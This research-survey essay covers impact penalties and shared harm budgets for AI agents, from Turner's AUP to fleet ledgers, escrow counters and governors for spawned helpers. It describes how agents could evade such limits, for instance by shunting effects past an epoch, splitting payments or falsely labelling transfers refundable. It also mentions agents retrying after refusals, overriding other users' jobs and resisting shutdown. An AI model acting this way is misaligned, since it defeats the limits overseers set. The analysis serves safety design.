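Turner's agent keeps a running total of its impact for an epoch, a long fixed period such as 100 years, and then resets it to zero. At every step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from then on. Once it has deleted a backup, the missing backup is part of the baseline, so only the running total still records the deletion, and the reset erases that record. An agent with a budget of 20 units per epoch could therefore cause up to 200 units of change over ten epochs without its running total ever exceeding 20.

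This may be tolerable with epochs of 100 years. But an agent whose state resets after each task has, in effect, epochs of an hour or less, unless something outside the agent tracks the total. Each copy also has its own budget, so a thousand copies have a thousand budgets. AUP penalizes an agent for launching a dangerous successor, because Turner considers that about as impactful as being the successor, but it penalizes no one when a company launches the copies.

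An agent could also delay its effects until after the epoch ends, which Turner calls impact shunting. The agent that wanted to delete the backup might schedule the deletion for the first minute of the next epoch. Even without scheduling a delayed effect, an agent may wait until late in the epoch to act, because the penalty captures less of an action's long-term effect as the end approaches.

Summing absolute changes prevents an agent from lowering its total penalty by repairing damage, but not by taking precautions beforehand. Suppose the staff would respond to the missing backup by rebuilding their whole storage system, and the penalty for the deletion would include that disruption. The agent could first send them a reassuring message, which would add a small penalty but make the later one much smaller without protecting the records.

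An agent may also get more done within the same budget as it becomes more capable. Turner considers an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware. Its budget would stay roughly the same, but it might make several times as many paperclips because it could use the budget more efficiently. This is good if people want the paperclips, but if the measure misses some kind of harm, that harm per unit of budget could grow too. A budget that was safe for one model might then be unsafe for its successor.

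Turner's main reply is a test he calls intent verification, which requires every action to leave the agent better able to do its own task than doing nothing would. An action that fails gets a penalty of 1.01, which is more than any task score can offset. The reassuring message frees no disk space, so it would fail. Turner speculated that every such trick contains at least one step that would fail the test, but he thought the simplest form of the test might be too strict. He also suggested that people commit in advance to shutting down any agent that stays idle for a long time and then starts acting again.

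In 2020 Turner still thought the idea behind AUP might be right, but he saw a decent chance that no simple, airtight implementation exists. He was no longer excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. Developers would be tempted to drop a safeguard that slows their systems, and the first to drop it could undo everyone else's restraint. He also did not see how limiting any single agent would keep the world from gradually becoming too complex and fast for people to steer. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had argued that this could happen without any more impact than people had intended. Turner thought the research was valuable mainly because it had clarified the concepts.

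Turner has since raised a more basic doubt about his own proposal, which treats a reward function as a description of what the agent wants. He now thinks this is a misconception, because reward shapes an AI during training and the trained AI need not want the reward. If so, the agent might never try to respect a budget written into its reward.

### Should repairs earn credit?

AUP uses gross accounting, which penalizes the agent for every change, including changes that reverse earlier ones. Net accounting penalizes only the difference that remains, so repairs reduce the total penalty. Deleting the backup and then restoring it incurs a penalty of 20 units under gross accounting and none under net accounting.

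In practice, the choice of baseline often decides between the two. Much of the evidence comes from work on relative reachability, a measure that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed at about the same time as AUP. Krakovna explains on the podcast AXRP that it penalizes the agent when states of the world become unreachable, or slower to reach, compared with the baseline. For example, pushing a box into a corner incurs a larger penalty than pushing it against a wall, because the agent can still slide the box along the wall. Unlike AUP, relative reachability penalizes only lost options, not gains in power.

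The simplest baseline is the state of the world at the start, but it makes the agent responsible for what people do. In one of Krakovna's small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person who will eat it. This baseline gives the agent a reason to push the sushi off the belt, since eaten sushi counts as a loss.

A better baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. This is net accounting, because an agent that undoes its own effects moves back towards the baseline. AUP instead uses the stepwise baseline, which is reset at each step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

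Two cases show what each baseline rewards. In one, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off and breaks. In the other, the agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind may blow in and knock things over.

| Baseline | After rescuing the vase | After opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction since the start (net) | Putting the vase back on the belt lowers the penalty | Closing the door lowers the penalty |
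| Inaction from now on (gross) | The agent leaves the vase where it is safe | Closing the door adds to the penalty |

Net accounting measures how far the world ends up from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. An agent built to save a vase from breaking then has a reason to break it afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Gross accounting adds up every change the agent makes, including those that reverse earlier changes, so it gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it. Turner's intent verification makes this worse because it penalizes actions that don't help with the task, and closing the door doesn't help with the shopping.

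Krakovna first preferred the stepwise baseline because it gives an agent rewarded for saving a vase no reason to break it afterwards. She later turned against it because it also gives an agent no reason to close a door it has opened, even if wind through the door will cause damage. She now suggests a baseline closer to inaction since the start, with the agent rewarded for as long as the vase is intact so that it doesn't break it. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task also has a reason to resist being shut down. They would rather let the agent reverse the steps it took toward its goal, but not the goal's consequences. This requires a causal model that distinguishes the two, and they leave open how to build one for tasks without a distinct goal.

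Both baselines have other weaknesses. For an AI driving a car on a highway, doing nothing causes a crash. The baseline of inaction since the start also becomes less useful the longer an agent runs, because nobody knows what the world would be like if the agent had been idle for the past five years. If a designer measures the gap from that world at every step and adds up the gaps, the agent is penalized repeatedly for one broken vase. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline for this reason.

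Net accounting can also miss the loss of other people's work when an agent's changes to shared files are undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to reverse an agent's edits when a colleague had changed the same file afterwards. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept both when they were in separate paragraphs, and made no change when they overlapped. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created could also delete a row that someone had since added. The database would then look just as it did before the agent started, so a net ledger that compared only the beginning and the end would record no impact.

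Waghmare and Sufi call an action exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. A ledger could reasonably restore the budget used by an action that is reversed under these conditions, provided that the repair also preserves other people's later work.

Such refunds would be rare. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that AI agents can use, of which 203 do more than read information. They rated only 31 of those 203 as allowing exact restoration and put 115 in the least reversible class. These draft ratings, made with AI help, may overstate reversibility. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI help, and judged 67 to be less reversible than the draft did and only six to be more reversible.

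### Side effects of language-model agents

Researchers tested most of these designs in tiny simulated worlds, where doing nothing is a well-defined action and a program can list every state. Neither is true of an agent that handles somebody's email. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating finished models.

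*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of changes the user had authorized, and any other change counted as collateral damage. For instance, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rates ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Every task contained a trap, such as two emails with the same subject, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

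This benchmark compares an agent's effects with what the user permitted, rather than with what would have happened without the agent. This comparison is much easier to check, and it works for agents that can't safely do nothing. But the benchmark doesn't measure the size of effects, so a run with one stray comment counts the same as a run that cancels a whole series of meetings. Each run also starts from a fresh copy of the office, so effects never build up across tasks. The flood at the archive would score zero, because every user authorized the email their agent sent.

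In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) try to adapt AUP's penalty to newer systems. They replace the list of goals with scores from several overseers and adjust the penalty's weight as the agent runs, so that the average rate of bad outcomes stays near a chosen target. Like G-CARB, this method limits a rate rather than a total.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority. A version of AUP's penalty comes fourth, above the task, so a better task score can't make up for extra impact. Nayebi also adds a running measure of how much control people have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each action can raise this measure by an amount that the designer sets, and the agent may not choose an action that would make its expected value higher than if the agent did nothing.

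Nayebi proves that if the agent keeps to its safety objectives throughout, the chance of the meter ever passing a level *λ* during *T* steps is at most exp(−*λ*²/2*T*). This bound weakens quickly as runs get longer. For a run of 100 steps and a level of 0.9, the bound is 99.6 percent, though the true chance may be far lower. Nayebi reports that the penalty can be computed for chats of about 4,000 tokens, and lists its extension to agents that use tools for hours as future work.

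## What happens when a fleet of agents shares one budget?

The irreversibility budget, unlike AUP, gives all of a company's agents a shared account. Bardia Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, designed it and tested it in simulation.

In one example, a company has fifty purchasing agents, each with a gate that allows orders of up to $50,000, and can tolerate a loss of $250,000 in all. Then one price alert reaches all fifty agents, and each places a large order. Every gate correctly allows its agent's order because it is within the cap, but the company may have committed $2.5 million, ten times what it can afford to lose.

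The company could lower the cap to $5,000, so that fifty orders would total at most $250,000. But then no agent could place a $20,000 order on a quiet day, and the company would have to lower the cap again whenever it added agents. With a shared account, one agent can place a large order while the others are idle.

### From an order to a charge

The company would rarely lose the whole $50,000, because it can often cancel an order, return the goods or resell them. The budget therefore charges only for the loss that would remain after such attempts. If an order costs *v* and the company gets back a fraction *r*, that loss is

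*L* = *v*(1 − *r*)

Nobody knows *r* in advance, so the simulations charge each order at the 95th percentile of *L*. Suppose the company gets back 75 percent of the price on average, but 60 percent or less one time in twenty. The average loss on a $50,000 order is then $12,500, and the charge is $20,000. A $250,000 budget therefore allows twelve such orders. A cap on face value would allow only five.

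When an agent proposes an order, the budget software checks the accounts of the agent, its workflow (restocking one warehouse, say) and the customer that owns the fleet. If all three have room, the software uses a method from databases and reserves the charge in each account, so that no other agent can use the same room while the order is pending. It confirms the reservations if the order goes through, and otherwise cancels them and frees the amount.

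The agents' individual budgets can add up to more than the group's budget. *The Controllability Trap* includes a scenario with eight surveillance drones, each with an irreversibility budget of 5, and a budget of 25 for the whole group. Any drone can use its full 5, but all eight can't do so on the same mission, because that would total 40.

A shared account also has to handle agents that split one large action into many small ones. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, found this problem in an earlier priced budget that covered a single agent's run and charged nothing for small payments. A $500 refund would have used 675 of a 500 budget, so the gate refused it, but ten $50 coupons paid out the same $500 and used none of the budget. Chen instead charges for the running total *E* of payments to a customer, at 1.5 × (*E* − 50) once it passes $50. That change alone would let seven coupons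 through before the budget ran out, so the revised gate calculates the charge for the whole batch before it pays any of it.

### What the budget prevented, and what it cost

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran their simulations 300 times. With per-action gates alone, the fleet of fifty agents overdrew by 2.4 times the company's tolerance, and a fleet of a thousand overdrew by 48 times, or $12 million on a tolerance of $250,000. The overdraft grew in proportion to the number of agents, as one would expect when no gate accounts for the other agents. With the shared budget and correct charges, no run overdrew.

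They also tried a circuit breaker, which halts the fleet once it detects trouble, but it reacted too late. In a burst, the remaining orders follow almost immediately after something goes wrong. The budget, by contrast, counts each order before it goes out.

It isn't surprising that the budget worked when the charges were correct. The results on cost and failure are more informative.

At first, the budget blocked little routine work. Even a budget of half the company's tolerance let 93 percent of it through, because most of the refusals fell on the burst. But a burst can use up the whole budget, and routine orders then have to wait for the next window. A larger budget leaves more room for them but brings back the risk of overdrawing. When the budget was twice the tolerance, up to 33 percent of runs overdrew.

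Some of this loss comes from having only one account. When one workflow ran out of control, another that was running normally under the same budget completed only 48 percent of its work. A sub-budget of 60 percent of the total raised this to 89 percent. The company can also let someone approve extra actions after a burst. With up to 50 approvals per window, 93 percent of the work after the burst went through, and the approvals added $75,000 of exposure, all of it recorded.

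Attackers could still do damage within the limit. When each account holder was capped at 5 percent of the budget, the amount an attacker moved by splitting up transfers fell from $459,000 to $200,000. The overall limit held against 40 colluding agents, but at 5 percent each, 20 of them could use the whole budget and leave nothing for anyone else.

A patient attacker who spread a campaign over three windows, with a fresh budget in each, did better and got 72 percent of it through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler added a longer ledger that covered all three windows, with a flat cap of 1.5 times the tolerance. It either shut down ordinary work along with the attack or made no difference, so a company can't just add a long window to a short one and expect both to work.

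### When the charges are wrong

In these tests, the simulation used the correct charges. A real company would have to estimate them, perhaps for a kind of purchase it has never tried to reverse, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also ran tests with incorrect charges.

| What went wrong | Runs that overdrew |
|---|---|
| Charges were half the correct amount | 32% |
| Colluding agents declared final transfers refundable | 77% |
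| A shared trigger cut recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same trigger, with higher charges after 5 of the burst's 50 time steps | 39% |

Charges that are too high make the fleet do too little. At four times the correct amount, it carried out only 5 percent of the value it proposed. Somebody would soon notice that the company had almost stopped buying things, but the ledger doesn't show when a charge is too low. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that charges should err on the high side.

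A ledger that distinguishes refundable actions from final ones let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value, though the advantage shrank to 1.2 times when the actions were more alike. But attackers can exploit the distinction. The second row shows that colluding agents could move $1.0 million by falsely declaring their transfers refundable.

Honest labels can be wrong too. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft ratings of 481 tools with the hints that come with the tools, such as whether a tool is destructive. The two disagreed on 118 tools, and for 33 of these, the hints implied effects that were easier to undo than the ratings did. Either source could be wrong, but choosing one over the other would change many charges.

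Some harms may have no sensible charge against a budget. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026), which Bindschaedler co-wrote, describes a scheme for compensating people when agents cause damage. It excludes data leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects because nobody can credibly measure their possible cost in advance. Those actions need a firm block or a person's approval instead. So an irreversibility budget, despite its name, is easiest to justify for losses that are mostly recoverable.

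The shared trigger is the most worrying failure because each charge can look right when the company sets it. Suppose the price alert was a mistake, or the supplier is in trouble, and every buyer now wants a refund. The ledger shows $240,000 for twelve approved orders, each charged at $20,000. If the company gets back only 25 percent of the price, it loses $37,500 per order, or $450,000 in total. The charges were too low because none of them allowed for all the orders failing for the same reason.

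Raising the charges during the burst helps only if the software detects the burst almost immediately. With a delay of ten time steps out of fifty, the fleet overdrew as often as it did with no detector, presumably because most of the damaging orders had already gone through. Switching from value at risk to expected shortfall would fix how the charges add up, but it wouldn't help much if the company estimated its losses from ordinary days, when suppliers were still giving refunds.

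Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge most of this. They say that the study tests an accounting method, and that the main unsolved problem is conservative pricing that accounts for shared causes. They also say that their constructed prices make the budget look safer than it would be in practice, while the lack of refunds in the simulation makes it look more restrictive. They did not test the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling.

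### Do agents in the same situation do the same thing?

A shared trigger matters only if agents tend to respond to it in the same way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for evidence of this in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo, which Yu and colleagues also used, tests agents with planted instructions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated customer-service tasks to test whether agents can deal with users and follow company rules.

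They sorted the actions that changed something outside the agent into six types: pay, refund, delete, update, send and create. These made up 22 percent of all tool calls. For τ-bench, they treated repeated attempts at the same task as a fleet, using the 165 tasks with at least three attempts. They shuffled which actions went with which tasks to see how often agents would agree by chance. The real agreement was up to 198 standard deviations higher than chance.

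That number shows less than it seems to. Yao and colleagues explain that τ-bench grades an agent by comparing the final state of a database with the one correct state for that task. Agents that succeed at the same task therefore have to make the same changes. If three agents all cancel an order at a customer's request, we learn little about how fifty agents with different jobs would react to a price alert.

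The AgentDojo runs are closer to that case, because agents with different jobs came across the same planted instruction. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each. On average, 84 percent of the agents that met a given instruction produced the same type of external effect, and the lowest figure was 48 percent. But there were only six types, so two agents that emailed different people about different things may count as producing the same effect. Attacks on this benchmark also often fail. In Waghmare and Sufi's set of 949 AgentDojo runs with planted instructions, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attacker succeeded in only 47. Some of the agreement may therefore come from ordinary work that has the same type of effect, or from models that are easier to fool.

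The recordings also contain actions but no losses, so they can't show whether recovery gets worse when many agents act together. That effect caused the overdraws in the simulation.

There is better evidence that copies of a model can make the same choice even when they should choose differently. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put four copies of a model in a group and asked each whether to take part in an activity. The copies couldn't communicate, and the group did best when about a third of its members took part. When all four copies received the same random identifier, 91 percent of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous. If the copies had chosen independently, only 19 and 22 percent would have been. The average participation rate was still about right, so testing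 one copy at a time could easily have missed the problem.

Using a mixture of models may not be enough to prevent this. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They subtracted the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and it made no significant difference whether the two came from the same developer. If these remaining parts have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average across *N* agents is

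(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. In this experiment, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so adding similar models could remove at most about half of that variance.

Acting alike isn't always harmful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when all the models read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

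Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, develop a theory of the same problem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They prove within their model that a fleet built on one foundation model has a shared risk that doesn't shrink as the fleet grows. Their numbers are only illustrative. They argue that monitoring can't remove this risk, and that companies should depend less on any one model. A shared budget is a more limited measure, because it restricts how much the agents can commit before somebody discovers a shared mistake but leaves them just as likely to make it.

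### Real agents with a shared limit

Simulated purchasing agents don't change their plans when money runs short, but language models could, so agents built on them might keep to a shared budget if they knew how much was left.

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) tested this with teams of three GPT-6 Sol agents that shared a limit of 20 commands. One agent planned the work, one carried it out and one checked it. All five ordinary teams went over the limit, running between 57 and 72 commands each. Five other teams could see a live count and ran a median of 29 commands, but four of them still went over. When software refused the twenty-first command, every team stopped at 20 and made about as much progress on the task as the ordinary teams.

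Five runs per condition is a small sample, and commands are much easier to count than losses. Even so, an earlier version of the experiment went wrong because the software counted the wrong quantity. Teams ran as many as 67 commands while the ledger's count stayed within the limit.

Agents may also keep trying after a refusal. Heng's software had to refuse between one and 32 extra commands per run. In Chen's tests of three models on database tasks, the models made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further proposals with a charge after the first refusal, depending on the model and task. If fifty agents kept trying like this, one burst of refused requests could become several.

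If a ledger accepts orders as they arrive, the twelve that fit after a price alert will be the first twelve, which may not be the most useful. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied how agents share a resource when each one works for a different person. Four to sixteen researchers had jobs to run overnight, and there weren't enough tokens for all the jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for a single agent that served everyone. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent.

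As the teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. The GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking. These agents shared a token budget rather than a harm budget, but a harm budget that runs short could cause the same behaviour.

Paliskara and colleagues got much better results by adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own. When they told the lead agent to rank jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the single agent that served everyone. Teams of sixteen also improved, but still did worse than the single agent.

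## How can copies that run in parallel keep to one total?

Suppose a company has five units left in its impact budget, and ten copies of its agent are each about to take an action that would use all five. If all ten check the balance before any of them records its use, each finds five units and goes ahead. Together they use fifty units, even though every copy checked first and read a correct balance.

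The mistake happens in the gap between reading the balance and recording the charge. Designers of digital money call this double spending, or spending the same money more than once. The gap can be long for agents, because a call to a language model may take several seconds and nobody knows its exact cost until it ends.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this race with three agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 under a shared spending cap of 60 units, where each call cost 23. In all 30 trials, all three agents read the balance before any had recorded a charge, and together they spent 69 units. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the race happens but not how often. Khan also found 11 cases of the same pattern in public bug reports about agent software. Those cases concerned money, but a ledger for harm would be open to the same race.

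### Three ways to close the gap

One remedy is a central ledger that checks the balance and reserves units in a single step, so that no other copy can act in between. When Khan added this, each agent had to reserve 31 units, a cautious estimate of what its call might use. Two reservations would have exceeded the cap at 62 units, so the ledger admitted one agent and refused the others. That agent's call used only 23 units, and two such calls would have fit under the cap at 46. Once the first call finished and the ledger released the 8 unused units, there was room for a second call, but none of the refused agents tried again.

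The bookkeeping itself is fast. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler timed a reservation and its confirmation at 2.6 microseconds on one machine, with everything in memory. The main delay comes from contacting the ledger, which every copy must do before every action. A copy in Europe may have to wait for an answer from California. Copies can also crash after reserving. If the ledger frees the reservation and the action did happen, the total is too low, but if it never frees it, part of the budget is lost. The software for running language-model agents described in *Agent libOS* (2026) cautiously charges the maximum when the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement.

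Giving each copy a fixed share of the budget avoids the waiting, because no copy needs to contact anyone, and the total still can't go over the cap. But a share can be too small to use. When Khan's three agents had 20 units each, none of them had enough for a single call. With a cap of 100 and shares of 33, all three ran. Copies also can't use what the others leave unspent, which is the same problem as with a $5,000 cap on each of the fifty purchasing agents.

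The third remedy, escrow, comes from databases. In the 1980s, databases commonly locked a whole record while one user was changing it. O'Neil, in *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), describes a customer who asks an order clerk about ten gross of widgets and then needs a moment to decide. The clerk wants to hold those widgets without freezing the rest of the stock. Under O'Neil's method, the database sets aside only the requested quantity. It grants a further request only if the stock would stay above its limit with every pending order filled.

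Later researchers extended the idea by dividing the whole remaining amount in advance into rights to spend, which copies can transfer to one another. The modern form is the bounded counter, which Balegas, Serra and colleagues designed for databases with copies on several continents (*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, 2015). Suppose three copies share 30 units. Each starts with rights to ten and spends them without contacting the others. A copy that runs low requests rights from the copy that has the most, and the amount requested is half the difference between their holdings. The copies therefore need to communicate only about transfers, not about each action.

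This is safe even when the copies have out-of-date information. Each copy records what it has spent and given away, and no other copy writes to that part of the record, so the copy's record always includes every right it has lost. The record may not yet include rights that another copy has sent. The copy then has more to spend than its record shows, and at worst it waits when it could have acted. If a message is lost, a copy could repeat its request and receive the rights twice. To prevent this, each request states how much the donor has sent so far according to the requester's record, and the donor ignores the request if it has already sent more.

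Balegas and colleagues tested the bounded counter in three data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe, with round trips of about 80 to 160 milliseconds between them. They started it at 6,000 and let users spend until nothing was left. The bounded counter never let users overspend. An ordinary replicated counter did, and the excess grew with the number of users. Most of the bounded counter's operations finished at local speed. A few had to wait for a transfer, and these waits became more common as the budget ran out.

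Dividing the rights saves so much communication because each share then has a single owner. In *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency*, Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) proved that an account with one owner needs no agreement among computers to prevent double spending, because the owner alone decides the order of its payments. If *k* computers can all spend from an account, those *k* must be able to reach agreement. No deterministic method can guarantee that they will when messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail.

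In the proof, ten copies numbered 1 to 10 share an account holding 20 units, and copy *p* tries to withdraw 20 − *p*. Any two of these withdrawals total at least 21, so only one can succeed, and the remaining balance is the winner's number. The copies can therefore use a shared account that never overspends to elect one of themselves, so building such an account must be at least as hard as getting them to agree.

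### When the network fails

In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch review a trade-off that the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000. When a network splits into parts that can't communicate, a system can't guarantee both that every part has the same up-to-date data and that every part keeps answering requests. A copy that loses contact with a central ledger must therefore either stop or act without knowing the balance.

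Escrow partly avoids this choice. Copies on both sides of the split can keep using the rights they hold without exceeding the cap, but they can't transfer rights from one side to the other. A copy that runs out has to stop even if plenty of budget remains on the other side.

Banks have often made the opposite choice. High Scalability's *Myth* recounts Brewer's example of a cash machine that keeps paying out when it loses its connection and sends the bank a list of withdrawals later. If a customer ends up overdrawn, the bank charges a penalty. A limit on each withdrawal keeps the loss small.

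This works less well for agents that can do lasting harm. A cardholder can use only one machine at a time, but 10,000 disconnected copies with an allowance of one unit each could together exceed the cap by 10,000 units within seconds. A penalty also doesn't restore deleted data. The company could count all the allowances against the cap in advance, but that is escrow again. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say that a ledger reconciled later is useful for monitoring but can't enforce a limit.

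### Free search, charged authority

These remedies divide a budget among copies that already exist. But an agent may also start helpers while it works, and those helpers may start their own. Deducting from the budget for each new helper would discourage useful exploration, while giving each one its parent's full authority would multiply the danger.

In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) proposes a way around this called Progressive Risk Vesting. Suppose an agent repairing a web service starts a dozen helpers to find the fault and draft patches. They work on a disposable copy of the code with no network access. If nothing they do there can cause the harm in question, their work uses computing time but none of the risk budget. A helper uses some of that budget when it asks for authority to do something that could cause the harm, such as deploying a patch or using a password.

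Software called a governor handles each request. It records which agent made the request, which agents that agent descends from, and the exact action requested. It rejects anything that breaks a fixed rule, estimates the risk of the rest, and compares this with the remaining budget. If enough budget remains, the governor deducts the estimated risk and authorizes one execution in a single step, so parallel copies can't use the same part of the budget. A retry uses more of the budget. Human approval doesn't exempt an action from the deduction, because it only creates a new request that has to go through the governor.

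The budget, δ, is a cap on the chance of any catastrophe during the whole run, however many helpers there are. The proof is short:

1. Before approving action *i*, the governor sets a charge *aᵢ* that is at least the chance that the action causes a catastrophe, given everything known at that moment.
2. Averaged over all the ways the run could have gone, the chance that action *i* causes a catastrophe is therefore at most the average of *aᵢ*.
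3. By the union bound, the chance that any of the first *n* actions does so is at most the sum of their separate chances, and so at most the average of *a*₁ + … + *aₙ*.
4. The governor never lets that total exceed δ in any run, so its average can't exceed δ.
5. This is true for every *n*, so it is true for the whole run, even one with no fixed end.

The first step is the only difficult part. As with any sum of risks, the actions don't need to be independent, and nobody has to know in advance how many helpers there will be or when they will stop.

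Wang gives an example of how that step can fail. Half of the possible actions are harmless, and each of the others has a 2*r* chance of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that can't tell them apart reports a risk of *r* for every action, which is right on average. But if the parent agent has a signal that identifies the dangerous actions and sends only those to the governor, each approved action has a risk of 2*r* while the ledger records *r*.

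With *r* at 0.5 percent and a budget of 5 percent, the governor would approve ten such actions. If they were independent, the true chance of catastrophe would be about 9.6 percent, nearly twice the cap. This can happen without any agent being malicious. Helpers with easy problems may finish inside the sandbox, so most requests for authority come from those with hard ones. The same filtering can recur at every level of helpers.

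A charge therefore has to hold for the actions the agents select, given all the information they used to select them. Wang's theorem assumes such charges and doesn't show how to obtain them. If the developer fixes the whole procedure in advance, they can instead test it as a whole. G-CARB does something similar when it replays complete episodes.

Wang also simulated the benefit of charging late. Each agent could write several drafts and use the one with the best score, which was a noisy measure of quality. With a budget of 5 percent and a charge of 1 percent, an agent charged for every draft could write only five. When the agent was charged only for the draft it used, the best number to write was 14, and the average result, after a deduction for drafting, improved by 5.75 percent. However, the simulation kept the charge at 1 percent no matter how many drafts the agent compared, and selecting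 among drafts can make that assumption wrong.

### When authority spreads

Wang's second result is about systems in which agents pass on authority without a cap on the total. Suppose each authorized agent produces *m* candidates on average, and each candidate has a chance *s* of receiving authority. Each agent then has *ms* authorized children on average. The outcome depends on whether this number is above or below one, much as it does with the number of people each case infects in an epidemic.

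If agents have fewer than one authorized child each on average, the chain tends to die out. With 0.6 authorized children per agent, there are 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 authorized agents on average, including the first, so the total risk is about 2.5 times the risk from a single agent. Cutting each agent's risk by a factor of ten therefore cuts the total risk by about the same factor.

If each agent creates more than one new agent on average, the chain of agents may never end, and an endless chain will eventually cause a catastrophe however careful each agent is. At an average of 1.4 new agents, the chance that the chain never ends is 51.1 percent, and lowering the risk from each agent can't bring the total risk of catastrophe below that.

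| Authorized children per agent | Total risk if each agent's risk is 0.5% | Total risk if each agent's risk is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

An agent that drafts three candidates at a time stays on the safe side if it promotes fewer than one in three.

These figures come from a simplified model in which agents fail independently and the tree can grow without limit. Real runs end, which removes the floor, though the risk may still be high. A fault shared by all the agents would create its own floor, even with fewer than one child per agent. The governor limits the danger in every case because it stops granting authority once its budget is used up. The result is therefore mainly a warning to developers who hope to make a growing fleet safe by improving each agent. Wang tested no real agents, and all the numerical results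 are synthetic.

### A ledger for expected harm

Wang's budget treats all catastrophes alike and limits the probability that any occurs. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that limits expected harm instead. Each action counts against the limit by its probability of failure multiplied by the severity of that failure, rated from 0 to 1.

CASEL's ledger records the same total expected harm, 0.01, for one action with a 1 percent chance of a disaster rated 1 as for ten actions that each have a 1 percent chance of a harm rated 0.1. Wang's scheme counts 1 percent of risk for the single action. For the ten actions together, it counts 10 percent if the smaller harms qualify as catastrophes and nothing if they don't. An expected-harm ledger suits losses of different sizes that an organization can absorb, but it is less suitable for something that must not happen even once.

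The ledger is an optional part of CASEL, which decides for each action whether an agent may act directly or first needs an automatic check, a sandbox or a person's approval. Only direct actions use up the budget. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected harm from these actions stays within the budget if every charge is at least the action's true expected harm, given the information available when CASEL decides. The bound does not cover harm from actions that went through a check.

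In their simulation, the charges were calibrated estimates, and the condition failed for 54 percent of the direct actions, because an estimate that is right on average will often be too low for a particular action. The errors largely cancelled out, leaving actual harm from direct actions 10 percent over a budget of 0.04 and 2 percent over a budget of 0.08.

More worryingly, serious harm occurred in 11.82 percent of simulated runs with the ledger, compared with 7.02 percent without it, for the same amount of computing. Once the ledger was full, the software sent even low-risk actions for extra checks late in a run, when the checks did little good. The version with the ledger also sent about half as many actions to a person for approval, which accounts for some of the difference. The simulation assumes how well each kind of check works, so the exact figures matter less than the mechanism. Even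 when a running total shows that a system has taken enough risk, it doesn't show which of the next actions most needs checking.

### What cannot be copied cheaply

All these ledgers depend on identifying whose budget an action uses. Giving each copy a separate budget fails, as it does in AUP, because the total grows with the number of copies.

Copying can also break escrow. The bounded counter is safe because only one copy ever spends a given set of rights. If an agent keeps its ten rights in its own memory and somebody duplicates the agent, memory included, two agents hold the same ten rights and can spend twenty between them.

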